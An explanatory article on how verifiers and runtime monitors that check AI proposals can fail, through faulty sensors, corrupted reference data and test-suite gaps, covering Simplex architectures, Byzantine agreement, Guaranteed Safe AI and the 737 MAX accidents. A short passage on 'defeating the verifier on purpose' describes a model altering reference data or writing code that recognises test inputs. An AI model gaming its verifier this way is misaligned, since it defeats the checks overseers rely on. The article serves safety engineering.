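# How the trusted verifier in an AI system can be wrong: faulty sensors, corrupted data and gaps in test suites

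## Where a verifier-based AI system places its trust

A verifier-based AI system has two components. A proposer, usually an AI model that nobody knows how to certify, suggests an answer or an action. A verifier, usually a much smaller program, compares the suggestion with a specification, an explicit statement of what counts as acceptable, and lets it take effect only if it complies. Engineers have used this arrangement for decades in flight control and in software libraries, and some AI researchers now propose it for powerful models whose inner workings they cannot inspect. It appeals to them because they may be able to show that the verifier is reliable even when they cannot show that the proposer is. The system's reliability then depends entirely on the verifier and on whatever the verifier itself relies on.

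In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI model to propose drug doses. A verifier calculates the maximum dose for each patient and blocks anything above it. It multiplies the patient's weight, read from a scale, by a limit in milligrams per kilogram from a dose table, then adjusts the result by a few rules, such as halving it for patients with poor kidney function. The hospital's programmers checked the rules with a test suite, a collection of example patients for whom they knew the right verdict. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a real precedent, the infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump as a whole has to be certifiably safe even though nobody can verify the patient.

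### Why checking should be easier than proposing

A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Wei counts this difference among the most important ideas in current AI. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) traces it to search, since finding a solution means looking through a vast space of possibilities, while checking means looking at one candidate. Anyone with a verifier can also propose solutions by generating candidates and testing each in turn, so the only difference between proposing and verifying is the amount of searching required. Whether a computer can always avoid that search is the open question of P versus NP. Most computer scientists expect that it cannot, though nobody has proved it.

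Language models show the same gap in at least one clear case. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that pass through every node of a network exactly once. The models learned to verify these routes accurately but not to produce them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one, the difference between picking a name from a list and recalling it unaided. A model that checks another model's facts has only the factual advantage, which depends on its training data.

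A proposer can make the check easier by supplying evidence. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y with a witness w, and a checker accepts the three only if w proves that y is correct for x. For example, a program might report that the nodes of a network cannot be divided into two groups without leaving a link inside one of them. A closed loop with an odd number of links is a sufficient witness, and a reader can confirm it by counting. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013), the checker fits on one page, which is short enough for a formal proof of its correctness. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that an error then goes unnoticed only if both the program and the checker fail.

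The advantage does not extend to every task. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but there is no known fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. A reviewer can easily confirm a security hole that someone points out in a program. Confirming that the program has no holes is harder because that claim, like many safety claims, covers every possible input.

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) concludes that an unreliable generative model is acceptable in practice where checking is far easier than generating. This follows if the check is right, but an easy check can still be wrong. For example, comparing a dose with a limit based on the patient's weight takes a single operation, but the answer can be wrong if the scale was faulty, and results about computational complexity can't rule that out.

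### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious version of this design, in which an AI system carries a quantitative safety guarantee. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which people can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The design needs a world model because harm lies in outcomes, and without one a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs. In the hospital, the limit in milligrams per kilogram reflects a crude world model of what a given amount of drug does to a body of a given size.

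Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Tests from a template with randomly chosen contents |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: a tool keeps changing its inputs in response to the system's behaviour |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: the tool also uses the system's internal states |
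| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | Level 7, plus a bound on how much remains uncovered after a finite run |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Producing such guarantees takes a lot of work even for simple software, and they hope AI systems will do much of the proving. People would not need to understand the proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check them. Critics doubt that anyone can write adequate world models and specifications for open-ended settings.

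This scale measures how thoroughly the verifier covers its model. Dalrymple and colleagues have a separate scale for the accuracy of the model itself. They also estimate how much a wrong model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, that minimum is about 37 per cent.

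### The Simplex architecture

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and keeping a trustworthy backup ready, since nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car. Control engineers have an older design for this, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose programmers have a fast sorting program that they cannot prove correct and a slow one that they can. A small verified guard lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. The guard also checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast program misses its deadline or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a human could take the fast program's place.

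Physical control is harder to verify, because often no one can say whether a steering command is correct. The Simplex architecture instead checks whether a simpler controller could still rescue the system after the command. It combines an advanced controller, which performs well but is unverified, with a simple, conservative baseline controller and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module is a runtime monitor, a verifier that checks a system during operation and can move it to a safer mode.

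*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the precise switching rule. Admissible states are those that satisfy every safety constraint. Recoverable states are a subset R of these, and if the system starts in R, the baseline controller keeps it there. A common technique shrinks R by a safety margin, based on the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step, so that the system cannot leave R between two checks. The baseline controller takes over once the state leaves this smaller region. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module can hand control back when the system is safe and stable again.

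The best-known examples come from aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground, whose fallback is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 pairs a sophisticated new controller with a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747, and the new controller is meant to stay within the region that the secondary one can handle. More recently, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance proof of the fallback controller with checks at run time. They prove that groups of simulated F-16s under neural-network control avoid collisions even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

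The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the guarantee lapses if an operating-system crash stops the decision module or the baseline controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) observes that the guarantees of precomputed switching rules also depend on the accuracy of the mathematical certificates behind them. In the version that *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes, both controllers receive the same sensor data. If the decision module also uses those data to estimate the aircraft's state, all three components will act on a false altitude reading.

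### Test suites as verifiers

The most common verifier in current AI work is a test suite, which runs a model's program on chosen inputs and passes it if every output matches the expected one. For mathematics questions, the verifier often compares the model's answer with a stored answer key instead. *rethinking verifiability* treats the two as different kinds of verifiable task. Answer keys, dose tables, maps and configuration files are reference data, stored facts that the verifier treats as true. Developers also train models on verifiers' verdicts, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

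An ordinary test suite sits at level 1 or 2 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* illustrates the weakness of such suites with a short function that should return the item just before x in a list. The function finds the position of x and returns the item one place earlier, which fails when x is the first item. A test suite catches this bug only if it includes that case. Omitting the case leaves a test-suite gap, which is a class of inputs or effects that no test examines.

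### What it means for a verifier to fail

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives dependability engineering's standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for years until some input activates them, and many errors disappear before they cause a failure.

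Faults, errors and failures form a chain, because one component's failure is a fault for the system around it. A worn part in the hospital scale is a fault. It puts a wrong number in the scale's memory, which is an error, and the scale fails when it outputs the wrong weight. That output is an external fault for the verifier and causes a new error, a dose limit that is too high. When the verifier then approves an overdose, it fails, and its failure is a fault for the hospital.

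A verifier can fail by passing something wrong or unsafe (false acceptance) or by rejecting something correct or safe (false rejection). Many papers call a false acceptance a false positive, but anyone who thinks of the verifier as an alarm would use that term for a false rejection. Either error can come from a component the verifier relies on. Slides in TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier* describe programs that check the proofs of automated theorem provers by relying on a second, trusted prover. Such a verifier misses faults if the trusted prover can "prove" falsehoods, and it reports faults that do not exist if the trusted prover cannot prove some truths.

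In these definitions, "wrong" means wrong for the intended purpose. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the function a system is supposed to perform, and acknowledge that the written specification may describe that function badly. A verifier that follows a defective specification exactly still makes false acceptances.

"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines trust as accepted dependence, which may be unthinking or even unwilling. Similarly, security engineers call a component trusted if it can harm you, whether or not it deserves trust. The trusted part of a verifier-based system is therefore everything whose failure can make the verdict wrong. In a hospital that uses a program to check drug doses, this includes the scale that weighs the patient, the dose table, the program and the computer that runs it. The program's own code may be the smallest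 of these. The test suite is also included to the extent that staff trust the program because it passed the tests.

### Three routes to the same overdose

Suppose the patient is a child who weighs 20 kilograms, and the true limit for the drug is 10 milligrams per kilogram. The child should receive at most 200 milligrams. If the AI model proposes 350 milligrams, the verifier should reject that dose.

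If a faulty sensor makes the scale show 40 kilograms, the verifier computes a limit of 400 and approves the dose, even though the table and the rules are correct. While the fault lasts, it affects everyone weighed on that scale, and a second scale would reveal it. A faulty scale can also read too low. If it shows 10 kilograms, the verifier computes a limit of 100 and rejects a sound dose of 180 for a child who needs it.

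When the reference data is corrupted, the scale is right but the table holds 20 where it should hold 10, so the limit is again 400. Someone may have mistyped the entry, or a memory chip may have altered it without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The wrong entry puts every patient who receives this drug at risk in the same way, on every ward that uses the table. Weighing the child again would not reveal the error, but comparing the table with an independent copy would.

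A gap in the test suite can lead to a false acceptance even when the scale and the table are correct. Suppose the child has poor kidney function, so the limit should be halved to 100 milligrams, but a bug in the program skips the halving. The model proposes 150 milligrams, and the program accepts the dose because its limit is still 200. The bug causes the false acceptance, and it went undetected because none of the test patients had kidney disease. When a test suite is itself the verifier, as when it checks code written by a model, the gap causes the false acceptance directly, and running the same tests again gives the same result.

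Whether an error is a sensor fault or bad reference data depends on where the verifier gets the value. If it took the child's weight from last year's medical record, an outdated figure would be bad reference data. The AI model proposing the dose may also use the scale's wrong reading of 40 kilograms. In that case, 350 milligrams fits the weight both components use, and their agreement adds no evidence that the dose is correct. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together.

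### Defeating the verifier on purpose

These cases can all occur without any intent by the AI. A model that tries to defeat its verifier, for example by altering the dose table or writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, poses a different problem. Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish malicious faults, which someone introduces to cause harm, from nonmalicious ones.

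Accidental verifier errors and errors that a model seeks out call for different evidence. A worn scale misreads regardless of what the model proposes, so a hospital that measures how often its verifier errs can estimate how often it will err next month, provided conditions stay the same. A model that searches for the verifier's mistakes can concentrate on the one case in a million that gets through, and the measured rate then predicts very little. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about testing, where an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The defences differ too. Sha requires that faults in the unverified part be unable to corrupt the simple part, and meeting that requirement against a deliberate opponent is a security problem.

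Accidental faults in a verifier and deliberate attacks on it are related, because an attack usually needs an existing weakness. A hospital that repairs its table and fills the gaps in its tests therefore also leaves a hostile model less to exploit. Training on a verifier's verdicts can also push a model towards answers that the test suite doesn't properly check, even if the model has no plan to exploit the gap.

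## Theory: what a verifier can guarantee when its inputs may be false

A verifier works from reports about the world. In the hospital, a proof can show that the verdict follows from the scale's reading, but a claim about the child also needs an assumption about how wrong the scale can be, which the proof does not establish.

### A guarantee for a braking car

Suppose an AI model drives a car, and a runtime monitor brakes if the car might otherwise be unable to stop before an obstacle. At speed v and constant deceleration a, a car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The monitor has only the distance r that a sensor reports, so its designers add a margin ε and let the AI model keep driving only while

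r ≥ v²/(2a) + ε.

If the sensor never overstates the distance by more than ε, the true distance is at least r − ε, which is at least v²/(2a), so the car can stop in time. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a margin of 2 metres, the car needs 40 metres to stop and the threshold is 42 metres.

Suppose the sensor sticks at 60 metres when the obstacle is 30 metres away. The monitor compares 60 with 42 and lets the car continue. Even full braking at that moment would end in a collision at 10 metres per second. Because the reading never falls, the monitor never brakes, and the car hits the obstacle at full speed. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to a car whose sensor is wrong by 30 metres. Some aircraft accidents happened in a similar way, when an automatic safety function acted on a false reading.

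A larger margin covers larger errors but causes more false rejections. Covering an error of 30 metres would raise the threshold to 70 metres, and the car would often brake when it had plenty of room. If the sensor can report anything up to its maximum range of 150 metres, a margin that covers every possible error is also 150 metres. The threshold is then above 150 metres at any speed, so no reading can reach it and the car can never move.

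Inputs other than distance can also be wrong. If the speedometer shows 20 metres per second when the car is doing 22, stopping takes 48.4 metres, which is more than the threshold. Even at 20 metres per second, stopping takes 80 metres on a wet road that halves the deceleration. The formula also leaves out the time between checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, which uses up the whole margin.

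Proofs of this type show that the true state is safe if the reported state passes the check and differs from the true state by at most ε. The verifier can evaluate the first condition from the report alone, but the second also depends on the true state, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as calibration tests or another sensor.

Designers can rarely promise that an error will never exceed ε, so they may instead claim that the probability of exceeding ε is at most δ at each check. The chance of at least one excessive error in n checks is then at most nδ. If δ is one in a million and the verifier runs ten checks a second, the bound for an hour's drive is 3.6 per cent.

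### Voting among sensors

With three distance sensors, the monitor can use the median, or middle, reading. Suppose the obstacle is 30 metres away, two working sensors report 29 and 31, and the third is stuck at 60. The median is 31 and the monitor brakes. If the faulty sensor had reported zero, the median would have been 29. An average is less robust, because one faulty reading of 90 metres would raise it to 50, above the threshold.

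If f of 2f + 1 sensors are faulty, the median reading still lies within the range of the working sensors' readings, whatever the faulty ones report. Counting the median itself, f + 1 readings are at or below it and f + 1 are at or above it, so each group includes at least one from a working sensor. If the working sensors' readings are all within ε of the truth, so is the median. With only 2f readings, f sensors could report 30 metres and the other f could report 60, and no calculation on the numbers would reveal which half was right.

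A braking monitor needs fewer sensors because understating the distance is much less dangerous than overstating it. If at most f sensors are faulty, at least one of f + 1 readings comes from a working sensor, so the smallest reading cannot overstate the distance by more than ε. A monitor that uses the smallest reading therefore needs only two sensors to prevent a false acceptance despite one fault. However, false rejections become more common, since either sensor can stop the car by reading too low. This method also requires an action that is safe whichever sensor is right. A verifier of insulin doses has no such action, because withholding insulin can kill a patient, and so can an overdose.

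### Agreement among computers

The argument for the median assumes that one reliable computer collects all the readings. If that computer may fail too, engineers can run several and take a majority vote on their results. This works only if the non-faulty computers start from the same inputs, and a faulty sensor can give them different values. Connecting all the computers to one wire does not solve the problem, because a faulty device can send a borderline signal that some computers read as 0 and others as 1 (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*).

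"The Byzantine Generals Problem" uses a story to describe a computer system with faulty components. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of these officers, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that must be the order he sent. The commander stands for the sensor, the lieutenants for the computers, and a traitor for any faulty component.

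Three officers cannot solve this if one may be a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying about a loyal commander, in which case Lieutenant 1 must attack, or the commander sent them different orders. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which is true, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if he received the order to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do different things.

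A fourth officer makes agreement possible. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two the value he received from the commander, then follows the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still holds two correct values. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and hold the same three values, so they reach the same decision.

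Lamport and colleagues prove that 3f + 1 officers are necessary and sufficient to cope with f traitors. If 3f officers were enough, three officers could cope with one traitor by each simulating f of the 3f, which is impossible. Approximate agreement, where lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, requires the same number of officers.

If officers can sign messages with unforgeable signatures, the bound disappears and loyal lieutenants can agree despite any number of traitors. A lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order, and if the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can discover this by comparing them.

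Lamport and colleagues point out that their agreement procedure only ensures that all the computers use the same value, which may be meaningless if the sensor is faulty. Three computers that agree on a false distance of 60 metres will all let the car continue. An important input therefore needs several sensors, and the computers must agree on each sensor's reading so that they all take the median of the same numbers.

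### Reconstructing the state from different sensors

Many systems have sensors that measure different things, such as distance and speed. A verifier can still cross-check them, because the laws of motion connect these quantities. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, give an exact condition for systems of the form

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t).

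Here x is the state, for instance a distance and a speed, u is the known control command, and y is the list of sensor readings. The matrices A, B and C describe how the system behaves and what each sensor measures. The term e is the error that an attacker adds, which can take any value for up to s sensors and is zero for the others. The set of attacked sensors stays the same over time.

A system is observable if its sensor readings over a period determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada prove that the state can be recovered despite s false sensors if and only if the system remains observable no matter which 2s sensors are removed.

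The number is 2s because two different states may both fit the readings, each on the assumption that up to s sensors are false. At most 2s sensors are false under one assumption or the other. The rest are correct under both, so their readings would be the same in either state and can't show which one is real. Conversely, if the system stops being observable without some group of 2s sensors, an attacker who controls half of that group can make the readings fit two states equally well. Therefore, no method can always recover the state once half the sensors are false.

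How many false sensors a system can tolerate depends on what its sensors measure as well as how many it has. If a car approaches a wall at constant speed, one distance sensor is enough to determine its state, because successive readings also give the speed. Speed sensors alone are not enough, because they don't measure the distance to the wall. With three distance sensors and ten speed sensors, removing any two leaves at least one distance sensor, so the system tolerates one false sensor. With two distance sensors and ten speed sensors, it does not, because removing both distance sensors leaves only speed sensors.

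This condition covers the worst case, and many accidental faults are easier to detect. In the car with two distance sensors, an attacker could make one of them report 60, 58 and 56 metres while the true distances are 30, 28 and 26. Both sequences fit a car that moves 2 metres between checks. A sensor stuck at 60 contradicts the ten speed sensors, so the verifier can discard it. A miscalibrated sensor that always adds 30 metres is as hard to detect as the attack.

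Shoukry and Tabuada also assume that the working sensors are exact. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) uses the same notion of observability to detect attacks when measurements are noisy, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends it to nonlinear systems. With noise, a small false signal can pass as ordinary measurement error, so the reconstructed state needs a margin like the ε of the braking monitor. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) concerns the size of that remaining error. Checking the condition can also take a lot of computation. If three of 20 sensors may be false, there are 38,760 groups of six to remove.

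### Acting safely when the state is uncertain

Even when the readings fit several states, a verifier may still be able to limit its approvals to actions that are safe in all of them. The monitor that uses the smaller of two distances does this. Control engineers build more general versions called safety filters, which pass on a proposed command if it is safe and otherwise modify it.

Many of these filters use a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in every safe state. For the braking car, h could be the spare distance d − v²/(2a), where d is the true distance. The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −αh for some positive constant α. The spare distance may then shrink, but it can't fall below zero, and once it reaches zero the filter requires full braking. This guarantee holds when the filter calculates h from the true distance. If the distance it uses is false, it can approve a command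 when the true spare distance is already negative.

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) notes that most existing methods reconstruct the state and then apply an ordinary filter to it. It proposes a method for attacks that may be too severe for this approach, and uses a bound to keep the calculation fast enough to run during operation. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) addresses nonlinear systems that take readings at intervals.

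*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes tests in which a filter kept a drone out of unsafe regions while one of its two sensor units was under attack. If the two units carry the same sensors, half of the sensors were giving false readings, so the condition for reconstructing the drone's state could not hold. The result suggests that safety can be easier to guarantee than knowledge of the state. The tests do not show how often the filter would fail in service or block harmless actions.

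### Common-cause failures

All these results assume a limit on the number of faulty sensors, so the value of redundancy depends on how likely it is that more will fail. Suppose each of three sensors has a probability p = 10⁻⁴ of giving a dangerously false reading when the system needs it. Two-out-of-three voting fails if at least two sensors do. If faults are independent, each of the three possible pairs fails with probability p², so the vote fails with a probability of about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻⁸. A single sensor is more than 3,000 times as likely to fail.

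Suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as ice or a shared calibration mistake. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. The probability that a common cause alone makes the vote fail is 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. Voting among three sensors is then only about 20 times less likely to fail than relying on one, and adding two more sensors makes almost no difference.

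| Design | Failure probability if faults are independent | Failure probability with a 5% common-cause share |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Two out of three | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | about 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three out of five | 10⁻¹¹ | about 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The 5 per cent share is illustrative. In the three-sensor design, the common cause matters more than independent faults at any share above about 0.03 per cent.

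It is hard to test whether a design is as reliable as it would be if its sensors failed independently. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁸ would take about 100 million trials without a failure. Engineers instead calculate such probabilities from the failure rates of single sensors, assuming that the sensors fail independently.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a calculation of this type in their proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Their example is a car that detects objects with lidar (laser ranging), cameras and radar. Sensors that use different physical principles share fewer causes of failure, but thick fog can impair both lidar and cameras. Experiments have found that separately written programs also sometimes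 fail on the same inputs.

### Tamper-evident sensors

An attacker is also a common cause, because someone who can alter one sensor can often alter others like it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) therefore calls for "provably valid sensors", which it presents as a research challenge. A system would compare readings from several sensors and use cryptographic signatures and checkable proofs to attest to its physical state. The hardware would also detect tampering. For example, a device might monitor its own temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic surroundings, and erase its secret keys (called zeroisation) if it detected an intrusion.

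A sensor without its keys cannot sign readings, so a verifier that demands signatures will ignore it. Tampering then produces a missing reading instead of a false one, which is much easier to handle. If faulty sensors can only stop reporting, f + 1 sensors are enough to tolerate f faults, because every reading that arrives is correct. An attacker can still disable sensors deliberately, a risk Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge. A car whose sensors were disabled would need some way to stop safely without them.

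A signature shows which device sent a reading and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the reading is true. Anyone who holds a heater next to an intact thermometer will get a correctly signed but false room temperature. Tamper detection also depends on further sensors inside the device, and any guarantee based on them needs an assumption about their errors. Tegmark and Omohundro would like proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack, which would require a model of every such attack.

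### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the strongest tool for controlling advanced AI, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. They imagine hardware that checks a safety proof before allowing a physical action. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without such a proof.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a world model does not solve the problem, because even after a flawless proof developers must still convince others that the model matches the world closely enough. He maintains a popular software-testing tool and considers formal verification useful, but he finds a substantial gap at each step from the properties people want to the specification, the implementation and reality. He would prefer developers to spend the time analysing particular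 threats directly. He regards the DNA proposal as far beyond present science, since biologists have yet to understand much of the genetic material in the human body.

Other critics add that a model needs measured starting conditions, which nobody can obtain in enough detail for a human body or a society. They also point out that a proof concerns a machine as its designers describe it, so a buyer has to check that the actual machine matches the description, with no defective transistor or hidden circuit. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves mention an attack in which a capacitor hidden in a chip opens a back door after a rare instruction gradually charges it. Better mathematics alone can't answer this objection, because somebody still has to inspect the chip.

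Defenders of the programme reply that a model can be useful without being exact. It only has to be a conservative over-approximation, meaning that the outcomes it allows include whatever actually happens. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier prove safety for all of them. For the braking car, the designers could assume a deceleration of at least 3 m/s² instead of exactly 5, which would raise the threshold at 20 m/s from 42 metres to about 69.

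For DNA, defenders propose checking only whether a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and they accept that this check would also block some useful gene therapies.

This answers the demand for exactness well, since "at least 3" is much easier to defend than "exactly 5". But the true value still has to lie within the range, and the wider the range, the less the verifier can approve. In the extreme case, the car can never move. Critics doubt that anyone can find ranges for complex systems that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Defenders accept that the approach suits well-understood domains such as electricity grids better than chatbots.

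Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The braking monitor's 2-metre margin, for example, is an explicit assumption that anyone can test against the sensor, though it may still be false.

Their other safeguards operate after deployment. The runtime monitor checks for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and the backup takes over if it finds any. The verifier can also approve the AI system for only a short period, after which the system stops or enters a safe mode unless it is approved again. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over ten steps holds with a probability of about 99 per cent. But a hundred such guarantees in a row cover a thousand steps, and the probability that they all hold is 37 per cent, the same as for one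 long guarantee. Short periods help only if each renewal uses new sensor observations that can reveal an error in the model.

### When the monitor and the baseline controller share a sensor

Suppose the car's AI model, runtime monitor and baseline controller all use one distance sensor, and a calibration error adds 30 metres to every reading. The readings fall at the rate expected from the speedometer, so the monitor detects nothing unusual. The reported distance reaches the threshold of 42 metres when the obstacle is 12 metres away. The monitor then switches to the baseline controller, which brakes as hard as it can, but the car hits the obstacle at about 17 metres per second.

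None of the defenders' safeguards prevents this crash. The conservative model allowed for an error of 2 metres, and the real error was 30 metres. Renewing the approval every ten steps does not help, because each renewal uses the same false distance. Whenever a false reading is consistent with all the others, the monitor gives the verdict that would be right if the readings were true. If the probability that such an error occurs and causes a crash is 10⁻⁴, the system's failure probability is at least 10⁻⁴, however good the proofs about its controllers are.

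The defenders' reply holds for the fault that the Simplex architecture was meant to handle, a bad command from the unverified controller while the sensors are working. Extending it to sensor faults requires hardware changes. The monitor could have its own distance sensor, based on a different physical principle, and use the smaller of the two readings. If each sensor overstates the distance with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the probability that both do so is 10⁻⁸ for independent faults, but about 5 × 10⁻⁶ if 5 per cent of the faults are shared.

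A simpler baseline controller can also rely on fewer measurements, so fewer sensor faults can affect it. Steering around an obstacle requires the obstacle's position, for example, whereas full braking does not require a distance reading, but something still has to trigger the braking in time.

Dalrymple and colleagues list verified sensors among the partial successes that may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not. Much of their larger programme depends on such sensors when the system acts in the physical world. A proof can show what follows if two sensors fail independently, but finding out how often they fail together requires tests and operating experience.

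## Accident investigations: safety functions that acted on false sensor readings

Much of the public evidence about false sensor readings comes from aviation, where official investigators reconstruct serious accidents and publish their findings. On five flights between 2008 and 2019, automatic functions that used between one and three sensors acted on false readings, and four of the five aircraft crashed.

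The functions involved were conventional automation that followed fixed rules written by engineers, and none of them checked the output of an AI model. Most still acted as runtime monitors, comparing the aircraft's state with a limit and taking over some of the controls if the aircraft seemed to have crossed it. The pilots had the role of the proposer.

In four of the accidents, the false reading was of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Small vanes on the side of the fuselage measure this angle. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and no longer produces enough lift to keep the aircraft flying.

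### One sensor: Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

The Boeing 737 MAX has a vane on each side of its nose that measures the angle of attack. An automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushes the nose down when that angle appears too high. In the original design, MCAS acted on the reading of a single vane.

Before the first accident, mechanics fitted a faulty sensor to a Lion Air aircraft, and the crew of its next-to-last flight had trouble controlling its pitch. The defect entry after that flight was incomplete, and nobody repaired the fault. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, traced this sequence in *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). On the next flight, Lion Air 610, the faulty sensor was the only source of data for MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not told the pilots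 that MCAS existed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) records in *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* that the aircraft hit the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off, and that all 189 people on board died.

Boeing had counted on the pilots as a second check. According to the KNKT's account of the design process, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed guidance from the US aviation regulator and assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds to a change in flight conditions. It had not examined repeated false activations. The Lion Air pilots took longer than three seconds, and the function kept reactivating. The KNKT concluded that the assumption was wrong and did not fit Boeing's classification of the hazard as merely "major".

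Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. In its *Preliminary Report* (2019), Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that an angle-of-attack reading became wrong shortly after take-off. The left stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at the same time and continued until near the end of the flight. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the bureau's final report, which gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS in response to the false reading.

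Investigators disagree about why the sensor failed. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, believes that an object, most likely a bird, knocked the vane off, and complains that the Ethiopian bureau left out the evidence for this. According to Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*, the sensor's manufacturer recreated such a strike in a wind tunnel and got the same almost instantaneous change in the reading. The French bureau, the BEA (2023), accepts the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but not the analysis of the crew's performance.

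The dispute matters less for the design of MCAS than for the design of the vane. A faulty part caused the first false reading and a bird probably caused the second, but MCAS reacted the same way to both. To protect against both, its designers only had to allow for the possibility that a vane might be wrong, without predicting why.

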